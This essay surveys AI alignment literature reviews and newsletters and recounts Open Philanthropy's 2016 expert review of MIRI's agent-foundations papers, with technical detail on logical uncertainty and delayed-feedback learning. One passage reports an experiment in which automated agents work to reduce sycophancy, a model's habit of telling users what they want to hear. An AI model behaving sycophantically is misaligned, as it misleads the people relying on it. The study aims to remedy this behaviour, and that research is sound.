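From 2016 to 2021, a writer who posts as Larks published a yearly review for people deciding which AI safety organizations to give money to. He had worked in institutional investment, and he compared each organization's research with its budget, much as an analyst compares companies. The last edition covers papers from December 2020 to November 2021. Larks wrote a paragraph on each of the more important papers and tagged it with a subject, such as agent foundations or value learning, so that readers could search by topic.

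Larks also thought that one paper's choice of vocabulary made its significance much harder to see. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda had proved limits on how much harm a program could do while learning to imitate a teacher. A post on the Alignment Forum explained that this work was about "mesa-optimizers", the forum's name for trained systems that pursue goals of their own, but the paper never uses the term. Larks suspected that referees were the reason. Academics, in turn, would have found the post hard to follow because they didn't know the forum's term.

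Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he reported 889 subscribers, far more than the number of people then working in the field. Each issue took 15 to 20 hours to produce and summarized new papers and posts, usually with an opinion from someone who hadn't done the research. Every summary also went into a public spreadsheet, which Shah considered the main product. He suggested using it for literature reviews, mostly to find ideas from outside academia, and recommended Google Scholar for academic ones.

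Two other things limited the newsletter's ability to prevent reinvention. Shah often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. He also kept strong criticism out of the public version, because he didn't want to alienate people and expected that talking to a paper's authors would improve his opinion of it about nine times out of ten. That policy seems reasonable for a newsletter, but it made subscribers unlikely to learn there that an idea presented as new had appeared before.

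Shah also worried about information cascades, though he thought the risk was small. If nearly everyone in a field reads the same newsletter, they may all believe something because it appeared there, and then take their agreement as further evidence. One reader agreed that the risk was small, since Shah kept his opinions separate from the summaries, and added that a second opinion on the same paper would reduce it further. Vocabulary may spread more easily than beliefs, though. A newsletter that repeats the forum's terms every week helps alignment researchers find each other's work, but they don't learn from it which terms economists use for the same ideas.

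The closest current equivalent is the Shallow Review, which began in 2023 with about 200 links. Its creators complained that nobody in the field knew what everyone else was doing, or which ideas people had abandoned or renamed. They tried to list every active research agenda, with the people working on it, some recent results and the main criticisms. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) has about 300 links. The latest edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025), has about 800 and covers the year to 30 November 2025. It also includes a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, which could keep newcomers from unknowingly reviving one.

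To compile it, Arb Research collected more than 3,000 links, used a language model to filter and sort them, and reviewed the rest by hand. The team spent about two hours on each entry and admitted to being specialists in almost none of them. Ten friends reviewed the draft, then the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. The result is useful for finding who works on what. It lists ten outputs for the year in agent foundations and 57 in red-teaming.

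It is much less useful for finding out whether an idea is old. The team searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and included the last term because some academics prefer it. They also looked through the papers of about 120 safety researchers and all the year's posts on the Alignment Forum. None of these searches would find an economist's paper on decisions under ambiguity, and they excluded anything from before December 2024. The 2023 edition had the same limit by design and made no attempt to cover work by academics who don't describe it as alignment.

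### Why reviews stop or fall behind

Summarizing a year's papers takes a great deal of work, and *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* calls drawing general conclusions from the summaries far more difficult. It praises Larks above all for doing this. Arb's team described the 2025 Shallow Review as substantially "a list of lists". A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had asked for a summary that fits on one screen, perhaps a table with the main alignment problems along one side. A list can include two agendas without showing that they address the same problem, and a reader who knows only one of them won't notice the overlap.

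Projects that depend on one person tend to end when that person gets busy. In his last review, Larks advertised for a research assistant because he was spending more of his time collecting information and less analysing it. Shah took on nine extra contributors, but more than half had stopped writing summaries by April 2021, when he published *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*. He had also become more selective, choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own view of alignment, and he warned that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field. In July 2022, after a gap of several months, he wrote in the newsletter that he had been busy and a little tired of it, and could no longer promise a weekly issue. The latest episode of the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, an audio version, is issue 173, from later that month.

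The amount to read also keeps increasing. Shah predicted in 2019 that he would not keep up, especially after the launch of the Alignment Forum. Arb's team estimated that the field was growing by about 20% a year, which would double it in under four years. They expected that listing everything by hand would eventually stop making sense, and were considering a version that updates continuously. Language models can take over some of the work, but they add mistakes of their own, including invented references, which are a serious error in a review meant to direct people to earlier work. Someone from one of the groups listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* commented that the titles given for the group's three outputs did not exist, although the links led to real work. The criticism listed beside them had an invented title and web address.

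The rewards for writing reviews and newsletters are small. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant for updating the 2023 edition. If that was the whole budget for the 2024 edition, it came to about $17 per link. Shah estimated that the Alignment Newsletter's first year took 300 to 400 hours he would otherwise have spent on something else, about as much as two of his research projects combined. Apart from one colleague, someone commented on its content about once every three or four weeks. One reader of *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* thought that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, and suggested finding a grant or charging subscribers.

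Several people have written new overviews of the field from scratch. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* lists at least five earlier overviews. When a researcher at Berkeley posted *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a commenter replied that his group had done something similar the year before, in a paper that linked to still earlier ones. Some of this repetition is useful, because people disagree about how to divide up the field. But the time might have been better spent correcting and extending an existing overview.

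Institutions seem better at keeping publications going. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was still publishing its newsletter in June 2026, when Hiscott (2026) wrote the 74th issue. An international group of researchers first agreed on a list of research priorities in 2025 and revised it as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). However, neither publication is meant to help theorists check whether a theorem is new. The newsletter is for readers with no technical background, and the Consensus sets out what researchers should do next.

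### The "Alignment Gaps" post

In 2024 a researcher at the telecommunications company Ericsson posted a review called "Alignment Gaps" on LessWrong. It covers four alignment topics and names academic work that the author thought alignment researchers had overlooked or underused.

The first is mechanistic interpretability, which the author compares with formal verification. Verification researchers translate a trained model into logical formulas and prove statements about it, typically that whenever the input lies in one range, the output will lie in another. The same methods can produce explanations with guarantees. For a model that approves loans, an explanation might be that it refuses every applicant whose income is below one figure and whose debts are above another, whatever else is in the application. Alignment researchers often object that these methods don't work on large networks.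 The author replied that modern tools can check networks with hundreds of millions of parameters in seconds, but the source was a personal communication, and the largest language models are thousands of times bigger.

The second topic is debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges. Two systems argue about a question, and a human decides which gave the more useful and truthful information. Researchers in argumentation theory have studied dialogues like this since at least the 1990s and defined which moves are legal, how each side may respond and what counts as winning. The 2018 preprint that proposed debate cites none of this work. Other researchers have since formalized debate twice, both times with tools from argumentation theory, which suggests that debate's originators could have used them from the start.

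The third is value alignment, for which the author recommends computational social choice, the study of methods for combining many people's preferences into one decision. The last is cooperative AI, which aims to get AI systems to work together for people's benefit. The author praises its founding paper for discussing earlier work on game theory and multi-agent systems, and suggests only that researchers also look at the literature on algorithmic fairness.

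These are good leads, but they don't show that alignment researchers had reinvented anything. Verification can prove that a network never gives a certain output without explaining how it computes the others, and most interpretability researchers want that explanation. Debate comes closer to a reinvention, but while the 2018 preprint missed relevant work in one academic field, it took its main theoretical argument from another, complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can use debate to settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which is believed to be far larger than the class the judge could settle by checking a single answer. The Ericsson researcher chose to explain only why the older work seemed relevant, not how it would solve alignment problems, so readers have to make the detailed comparison themselves.

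The post's readers were friendly. One had not heard of argumentation games and was glad to learn about them, but thought some of the complaints were like asking why a paper on human psychology doesn't cite research on mice. On this view, a paper about neural networks can ignore methods for explaining decision trees. The same reader asked whether the author had read a book that the post recommended on preferences. The author had, and replied that researchers don't need to cite everything relevant, but should do a quick search with similar keywords and address any closely related work they find. Slepnev's search for "quining cooperation" would have met this modest standard.

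"Alignment Gaps" skips agent foundations as too broad and vague, and its author suspected that almost any academic research on autonomous agents could be relevant to it. Shah had also left out much of this work, and Ji and colleagues gave it no chapter. Agent foundations therefore has the field's longest record of repeated results but has had the least help from literature reviews. This may be because few people know both the forum work and the logic, economics or statistics it resembles, as a useful review would require.

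### Whether reviews have changed anyone's work

There is little evidence that any of these reviews affected what researchers did. Shah tried to work out whether his newsletter was worth the time, but could not. He was fairly confident that it had improved the field's reputation, but much less sure that it had achieved its main purpose of getting researchers to follow work outside their own speciality. He was no more certain two years later.

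The subscriber figures also don't show whether anyone changed a project. In 2019, between 10 and 15% of 889 subscribers clicked on a link in a typical issue, or about 90 to 130 people. In 2021 the figure was 4% of 2,443, or about 100. The audience had nearly tripled, but about the same number of people clicked through to a source. Shah thought this was partly because he was covering fewer articles and explaining them more fully. By early 2022 the newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry.

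Some readers said they relied on the newsletter, and one wrote that without it they would not know how to find all the relevant new papers and posts. A reader of "Alignment Gaps" said it had motivated them to make a similar comparison between interpretability and fields such as program synthesis, in which computers write programs to meet a specification. That is the most direct response to any outward-looking review discussed here, but the reader was only stating an intention.

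Readers have corrected the reviews themselves. Larks fixed a mistake about who advised a fund, and the 2024 Shallow Review restored a section on a researcher from the previous year's edition after he pointed out that he was missing. But none of the reviews or retrospectives mentions anyone withdrawing a claim of novelty or dropping a project after finding an earlier version listed in one. This may still have happened, since people rarely announce that they gave up an idea after some reading. There is a record of Slepnev finding program equilibrium, but he was searching for something else at the time.

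The only measured effect of literature reviews comes from an experiment with AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set teams of agents to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in a small model. Agents that began with a literature review achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement, while agents without one achieved 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. The researchers ran each condition only once and treat the result as suggestive. They also measured only how well the agents' methods worked, not whether the review kept the agents from repeating earlier work.

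### How to write an outward-looking review

The reviews above suggest that a review that looks outside the field should be narrower than most of them. Reviewing everything relevant to value alignment would take years and still be shallow. It is better to choose one question that alignment researchers are working on and state it in words other fields would recognize, such as "How should a system combine the preferences of people who disagree?" A specialist can tell whether an answer to such a question is complete, which is impossible with a topic as broad as agent foundations.

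The next job is to search several fields. Computational social choice is an obvious place to start for this question, but economists, political scientists and argumentation researchers have also worked on it. A reviewer who knows only one of these fields should find a co-author or a reader from another.

The reviewer can then put the equivalent terms in a table, with a column for what the older work leaves open. "Alignment Gaps" has no such column. For the question about preferences, the table might begin like this:

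| In alignment work | In the older literature | What the older work leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting people's ratings of a model's answers | Preference elicitation | Whether quick ratings reveal what people care about |
| Training one reward model on many people's ratings | Preference aggregation | Whose ratings to include, and whether the result carries over to new questions |
| Deciding what to do when values conflict | Reasoning with preferences, value-based argumentation | How to get a trained network to follow the chosen rule |

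Each row needs a result that readers can check. For the second row, suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its scores can't match all three majority preferences, and a standard reward model trained equally on these comparisons would give all three answers the same score. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, every method of combining rankings must violate at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions.

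The review should also explain where such a result stops applying. Arrow's theorem covers methods that use only rankings, so it doesn't rule out a system that also measures how strongly people feel, on a scale that is comparable between them. An alignment researcher who reads only that Arrow proved the problem impossible might give up too early, although one who has never heard of the theorem might spend months looking for a method that cannot exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is a useful model here. It compares AI safety practice with established risk management, separates problems that lack scientific consensus from those where AI developers' practices conflict with the established framework, and identifies who is best placed to work on each. A theorist could use the same approach to separate questions that nobody has answered from those that another field answered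 under different assumptions.

This kind of review is easier to maintain than one that covers only alignment research, because established results such as Arrow's theorem don't need yearly revision. The alignment terms and the list of open questions will need updating. The reviewer should give the search date and search terms, keep the table in a file that others can copy and edit, and name someone who has agreed to take over. Arb's team already publishes its data and code. A funder could pay for a check every two years, including an hour or two from a specialist in each field, which would cost much less than a weekly newsletter. The reviewer might also submit the review to a journal, such as the new Alignment Journal, so that it counts as a publication and academics can cite it.

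## What academic reviewers said of MIRI's papers in 2016

In 2016, before deciding on a grant, Open Philanthropy sent MIRI's research to specialists, asked them whether it was new, and published most of their answers. These answers are the best-documented academic assessment of agent foundations.

### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Three of the five were finished papers, and another was an unfinished draft by Kosoy, "Optimal Predictors". MIRI had not written up the fifth, on "logical induction", so it presented that result in person.

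Open Philanthropy commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Its four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also wrote reviews, two for each paper. Separately, the programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make AI safer.

The external reviewers answered set questions about whether they knew of other groups working on similar problems, what the conclusions would add to existing knowledge, whether the paper built on the most important earlier work, and how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. The suggested answers to the last question ranged from a graduate student with a month to spare to a handful of people in the field with six months. These are good questions for catching reinvention, although nobody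 asked the reviewers to search for earlier versions of the results. The advisers had a different form, mostly about AI risk, on which comments about novelty were optional.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the three finished papers, five by external reviewers and four by advisers. Open Philanthropy kept the reviews of Kosoy's draft private and reported only that they were very mixed. No external reviewer saw the logical induction result, because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential.

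The review also left out the solution to the grain of truth problem, a paper on MIRI's own list that Soares expected to impress outsiders more than the others. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff and wanted to avoid results from collaborations with Christiano. The paper may have been left out because it relies on reflective oracles, which Christiano had helped to develop.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

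The most successful paper was "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. HOL is a logic used in proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs line by line. Fallenstein and Kumar were thinking of software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must check its own successor the same way, so the old version needs to trust proofs made by a system much like itself. To trust them fully, it would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

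Fallenstein and Kumar get around this by giving each version slightly weaker assumptions than the last. Each version assumes that a certain number of "inaccessible cardinals" exist, which are sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove there are any. A system that assumes five of them can trust the proofs of a successor that assumes four, which can trust one that assumes three, and so on. They wrote software that produces the necessary proofs for any starting number.

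The external reviewer thought the paper built on the right earlier work, "especially since one of the authors was involved in some of that work". The reviewer added some references, including one to Bruno Barras, who had already used inaccessible cardinals in this way in another proof assistant. The paper's new contribution was a working tower of any height in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and that one of them could probably finish it in well under a year.

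One criticism in the review was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program. Another was that they did not seem to have built a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which the application would need. Both advisers doubted that AI systems would reason by proving theorems, though one called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of.

This paper had also gone through ordinary peer review at a theorem-proving conference. Kumar probably had a good deal to do with its reception, as a major contributor to HOL who could write for HOL specialists in their own terms.

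### Probabilities for unproved statements

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) is about how to assign sensible probabilities to statements like the one about the distant digit of pi. A "coherent" set of probabilities gives 1 to every theorem, and no program can compute such a set. A program can approach one gradually by moving a statement's probability to 1 once it finds a proof. But until then it can assign any probability, which doesn't help someone who needs an estimate before the computation finishes.

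Inductive coherence is a stricter requirement. Suppose a fast program prints an endless list of theorems whose proofs get longer too quickly for anyone to find them in time. An inductively coherent reasoner must still assign these theorems probabilities that approach 1 as it goes down the list. If the program instead prints groups of three statements, exactly one of which is provably true in each group, the sum of each group's probabilities must approach 1. Garrabrant and his coauthors described an algorithm that meets the requirement.

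One external reviewer didn't know of anyone doing anything quite like this, but would have asked for a comparison with E. Mark Gold's work if refereeing the paper for a journal. In the 1960s Gold studied learners that see more and more sentences of a language and must eventually settle on a correct grammar for it. His theory and the paper's both require the learner to be right eventually, but set no deadline. The reviewer said Gold's approach had largely given way to Leslie Valiant's, which requires an answer that is probably approximately correct from a limited amount of data. That history would have been useful to MIRI, because the reviewer's main complaint was that a user who stops the algorithm early can't tell how far its estimate is from the final one.

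The other external reviewer pointed to proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be. Someone who can use only short proofs of a certain type may be unable to rule out things that are impossible. Researchers can use methods called convex relaxations to give statements values between 0 and 1 that this limited reasoner can't show to be inconsistent. These values can serve as the reasoner's probabilities. This seems closer to MIRI's problem than Gold's work does, because it ties the probabilities to a limit on computation. The reviewer noticed that another paper on MIRI's website mentioned some of these proof systems, also without citations.

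Garrabrant and colleagues cite several dozen works, from 1950s and 1960s papers on probability and logic to research on databases with uncertain entries, so neither omission came from neglecting the literature in general. They had searched logic and AI thoroughly, but the missing comparisons were in learning theory and complexity theory.

Both external reviewers were lukewarm about the result itself. One pointed out that the algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and the other wanted a natural example in which it gives sensible probabilities and older methods don't. Soares replied that the existing ideals of reasoning couldn't be computed at all, so a doubly exponential algorithm was progress. He agreed that a natural example was missing and supplied one. Peano Arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of induction, and some older methods treat them as independent. If each has probability 0.9,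 a hundred of them are all true with probability 0.00003. The whole infinite set has probability zero, so these methods can't take the axioms as given and reason from them. The paper would have been better with this example.

### Learning from delayed feedback

The third paper, on online learning, got the most detailed criticism, from a reviewer who knew the field well. An online forecaster normally sees each outcome before making its next prediction. It draws on a set of "experts", which can be very simple rules. Its regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best expert in hindsight. With a good method, the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

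A standard method is the exponentially weighted average forecaster. Every expert starts with the same weight. In each round, the forecaster predicts the weighted average of the experts' advice. It then multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's loss in that round and η is a fixed learning rate. If η is 0.5 and one expert's total loss is ten points lower than another's, that expert has e^5, or about 150, times the other's weight.

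In practice, feedback often comes late. A website has to choose the next advertisement before it knows whether anyone will click on the last one. In 2002 Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich solved the case of a fixed delay by running several copies of a forecaster in rotation. If outcomes arrive two rounds late, three copies are enough, because each has its feedback by its next turn.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extended this to delays that vary. Its algorithm gives each round to any copy that isn't waiting for feedback, and creates a new copy if all of them are. The regret bound depends on G, the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once, rather than the length of the delays. If the original forecaster has regret of at most √n after n rounds, the copies together have regret of at most √((G + 1)n). For 10,000 rounds and G = 24, the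 bound rises from 100 to 500. *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* (Quanrud and Khashabi, 2015) showed that two standard algorithms work almost unchanged, with regret roughly proportional to the square root of the sum of the delays.

MIRI's problem had no limit on the delays. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor showed that no method can guarantee vanishing average regret in this setting. They then gave an algorithm, EvOp, whose predictions eventually match those of an ideal expert if the set of experts contains one.

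The specialist reviewer listed nine papers and theses on delayed feedback, some of which MIRI had missed, and corrected MIRI's account of another. MIRI had written that Joulani and colleagues assumed bounded delays, but their main theorem requires only that the delays don't depend on the forecaster's predictions. MIRI's revised version of September 2016 still contains the mistake. The second external reviewer believed that nobody else had considered unbounded delays, so even a reviewer from a neighbouring part of machine learning could miss the earlier work.

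### Where the standard method fails

The exponentially weighted forecaster is the standard method that, according to Soares, fails in the paper's environment of fair coins. In this environment the rounds come in blocks, each much longer than the one before. A fair coin decides a whole block: every outcome in it is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The forecaster sees none of these outcomes until the block is over. There are three experts, who always predict 1, 0 and 0.5. Suppose that the loss is the squared error and that the first three coins land tails, tails, heads:

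| Rounds in block | Coin | Loss of "always 1" | Loss of "always 0" | Loss of "always 0.5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tails | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | Tails | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 1,000 | Heads | 0 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Total: 1,110 | | 110 | 1,000 | 277.5 |

Nobody can predict a fair coin, so 0.5 is the best prediction. But "always 1" is now 167.5 points ahead of "always 0.5", so the weighted forecaster gives it practically all the weight and predicts 1 for the whole next block of 10,000 rounds. Its loss will be about 0 or about 10,000, depending on the coin, or 5,000 on average. The "always 0.5" expert is certain to lose 2,500. The forecaster never recovers, because each new block is at least nine times as long as all the earlier ones together, and the latest coin always determines which expert is ahead.

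The obvious fix is to lower the learning rate over time. A common choice is a rate of 1/√t after t rounds, but this still gives "always 1" about 150 times the weight of "always 0.5" after 1,110 rounds. If the next coin also lands heads, the ratio will be about 100 billion.

Soares was therefore right that the standard method fails. The specialist also said that the existing framework would have been enough, and Soares's answer to that is weaker. That framework can describe this environment and show why the usual guarantees are useless there. During the fourth block, up to 10,000 of 11,110 outcomes are outstanding, so the bound of Joulani and colleagues allows a regret of more than 10,000. Quanrud and Khashabi's bound also grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If MIRI had put the example this way, a specialist would have understood it quickly. Instead, the specialist read the paper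 and still asked why MIRI hadn't used the weighted forecaster, so the needlessly unusual notation probably hid the paper's best argument.

Researchers had already used a similar example, in which outcomes stay the same for blocks as long as the delay, to show that Weinberger and Ordentlich's method was optimal. MIRI changed the example by letting the blocks grow.

EvOp's central device was already in the paper by Joulani and colleagues, which MIRI cited. Neither the review nor Soares's reply mentions this closer overlap. EvOp compares experts only on a thinned-out series of rounds, in which the outcome of each round is known before the next begins. In the example, it counts each coin once, so "always 0.5" soon comes out ahead. Each copy in Joulani and colleagues' pool also runs on such a series, because it makes no new prediction until it has feedback on its last one. The pool wouldn't solve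 MIRI's problem, because nine out of ten copies in each new block would be new and untrained. EvOp applies what it learns from the thinned-out series to every round. It also allows infinitely many experts, which may abstain.

EvOp is also extremely slow. After twenty coins, the cautious expert would lead by 5 points on average, but the twentieth block begins only after about 10^19 rounds. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor wrote that calling their bounds "weak" was an understatement. The specialist found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to use unlimited computing power on a question about limited computing power.

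The second external reviewer objected to the argument against regret, pointing out that the cautious expert does best in expectation in the example and that its regret looks bad only after the coins have landed. This is a fair criticism of MIRI's reason for abandoning regret as the measure, but it doesn't show that the weighted forecaster does well, because the weighted forecaster does worse than the cautious expert in expectation too.

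### The gaps in the proofs

The specialist could not confirm the main theorem, but expected that MIRI could repair the proof with considerable effort. One gap was that the proof applied a probability bound for a fixed number of rounds to a number of rounds that was itself random. For example, showing that a gambler is unlikely to be far ahead after exactly 100 bets doesn't show that they are unlikely to be far ahead at a moment that depends on how the bets turned out. The specialist suggested bounding the probability for every possible number of rounds separately.

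Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote a note of clarifications, and the revised paper adds up the probabilities over all possible numbers of rounds, much as the specialist had proposed. MIRI made this correction even though a commissioned review has no editor who can insist on changes.

The reviewers differed widely on how hard the results were. The specialist thought a postdoc or junior professor could reproduce them in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. The second external reviewer thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. Both said the results were new or that they knew of no earlier ones, and the specialist said explicitly that the impossibility result, though trivial, had not appeared before. An adviser came closest to calling the work a reinvention, arguing that the paper added little to what people already knew about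 learning from unrepresentative training examples, namely that such examples do no lasting harm if the correct rule is among the candidates. Soares replied that MIRI's guarantee was stronger than the usual one and that its data weren't independent, which the adviser had acknowledged.

Researchers have continued to study delayed feedback. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) and *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (2021) both extend their methods to unbounded delays, using the field's standard framework.

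### What Soares predicted

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave a probability that external reviewers would find each paper bad, "meh" or good:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | One review, very favourable |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two lukewarm reviews |
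| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two mostly negative reviews |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews |

He gave the omitted grain of truth paper at least a 40% chance of a good reception. His forecasts were reasonable for the two papers on logical uncertainty but wrong for the HOL paper, which he expected most reviewers not to understand. He was right that reviewers would ask why the online learning paper hadn't used obvious simplifications. But he wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, and the specialist found some.

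Open Philanthropy noted MIRI's view that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is true, lukewarm reviews are little evidence of the work's quality. But someone who thought the papers were weak would also have predicted lukewarm reviews, so we can't tell from the forecasts which explanation is right. The review of the HOL paper is some evidence against MIRI's view, since the reviewer was impressed without any discussion.

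### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It judged that the reviewed work together was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially more in that time.

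Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about 30% of what MIRI had spent in 2015. Had its verdict been favourable, it would have given about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It did not refuse altogether, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and because Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time that MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

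### Objections to the exercise

The reviewers saw each paper alone, whereas MIRI valued two of them mainly as a pair. According to Soares, neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the online learning paper was particularly compelling by itself. The first respected logical relationships between statements and the second learned statistical patterns, but surprisingly, the simple methods for doing each didn't fit together. Work on combining them led to *Logical Induction* (2016), which no external reviewer saw. This is a good reason not to treat the reviews as a verdict on the whole programme, but it doesn't excuse the missing references.

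Yudkowsky objected in advance to judging the work by its difficulty. He expected useful ideas in AI safety to have very simple cores, so reviewers who hadn't spent years on the problem would think they could have come up with the ideas themselves. Posing a problem clearly can be worth more than a hard proof. But an unimportant idea can look just as simple as an important one, and outsiders can tell which it is only if other people later use it.

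For the same reason, the comparison with a graduate student may be unfair if it is based only on how hard the theorems are. A student left alone for three years might never have thought of these problems. But the reviewers also looked beyond difficulty. The one who brought up Gold gave five reasons why inductive coherence was not a useful model of a reasoner with limited computing power, and thought its authors had lost sight of their motivation.

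The reviews are also weak evidence about novelty. Three of the five external reviewers named work that MIRI had overlooked, misdescribed or not compared with its own, and none said that a paper's main result already existed. But some left the question about earlier work blank or answered it in a sentence. The reviewer who wrote that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities" admitted to having looked only casually at its other papers. The reviews are anonymous, so readers can't judge how much each reviewer knew.

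The specialist's advice came too late to save MIRI's researchers much work, because they had already posted the online learning paper in April 2016. If they had asked someone in that field a short question a few months earlier, they would probably have received the same list of papers, and with it a familiar notation and a good part of EvOp.

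## Submitting formal results to computer science and logic venues

MIRI also submitted a fair amount of work to conferences and journals, whose referees, unlike Open Philanthropy's reviewers, could accept or reject it. Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016) lists seven conference papers that resulted from that year's research or were published that year, along with five workshop papers and one journal article. MIRI's researchers and collaborators also wrote 139 posts on the Agent Foundations Forum in 2015. There was not yet a paper on their work on programs like FairBot, which Bourgon called their most novel work on decision theory.

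The table traces some of the main formal results, and a few recent ones, from their first public version to a refereed venue. Most of the earlier dates come from MIRI's publication list and revision record.

| Result | First public version | Venue | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (AI that accepts correction) | 2014 | AAAI 2015 (workshop) | A few months | No changes listed |
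| Reflective oracles | August 2015 | LORI 2015 (conference) | 2 months | Shortened to five pages |
| Benford test for unproved statements | October 2015 | AGI-16 (conference) | 9 months | Edited, one author added |
| Bounded Löb theorem | February 2016 | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 (journal) | Nearly 4 years | New title |
| Inductive coherence | April 2016 | None listed | – | New title |
| Grain of truth | June 2016 | UAI 2016 (conference) | None | Corrected and extended in 2025 |
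| Logical induction | August 2016 | TARK 2017 (conference) | 11 months | New title, proofs left out |
| Robust program equilibrium | Unknown | *Theory and Decision*, 2019 (journal) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grain of truth, new version | August 2025 | None when announced | – | Fuller proofs, new results |
| Solomonoff induction with reflective oracles | 2026 | None (fellowship project) | – | – |

AAAI and UAI are established AI conferences, and AGI is a smaller one on artificial general intelligence. LORI is for logicians, and TARK is for computer scientists, economists and philosophers who study rationality and knowledge. Caspar Oesterheld, who did not work at MIRI, wrote the robust program equilibrium paper, so MIRI's records don't cover it.

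The conference papers all appeared within a year of their first public version, while Andrew Critch's journal article took nearly four. It is unclear how much of that time the referees took. The table also makes this route look easier than it is, because authors rarely announce conference rejections.

### What referees objected to

Venues like these seldom publish their referees' reports. The closest thing to a public record is a remark by Soares, who expected Open Philanthropy's reviewers to react to "Inductive Coherence" much as referees for the IJCAI conference had reacted, apparently to the same paper. He thought they would find it well written and correct, but would say that "it's not clear that the math was actually hard" and wouldn't quite understand what problem it solved or what it could be used for.

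None of these complaints is about novelty. Soares did expect a few reviewers to think the paper terrible, perhaps because it "didn't cite the right related work", which he classed as a pet peeve. Both external reviewers then named a relevant field that the paper had left out.

### The logical induction criterion

Logical induction is the most ambitious result in the table. It describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities daily, while a theorem prover slowly works out which statements are true. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 30%, anyone can buy or sell that share for 30 cents.

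A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day based on the prices. Its holdings have a possible value for each way of labelling the statements true or false that fits what the prover has established so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner. Roughly, a trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

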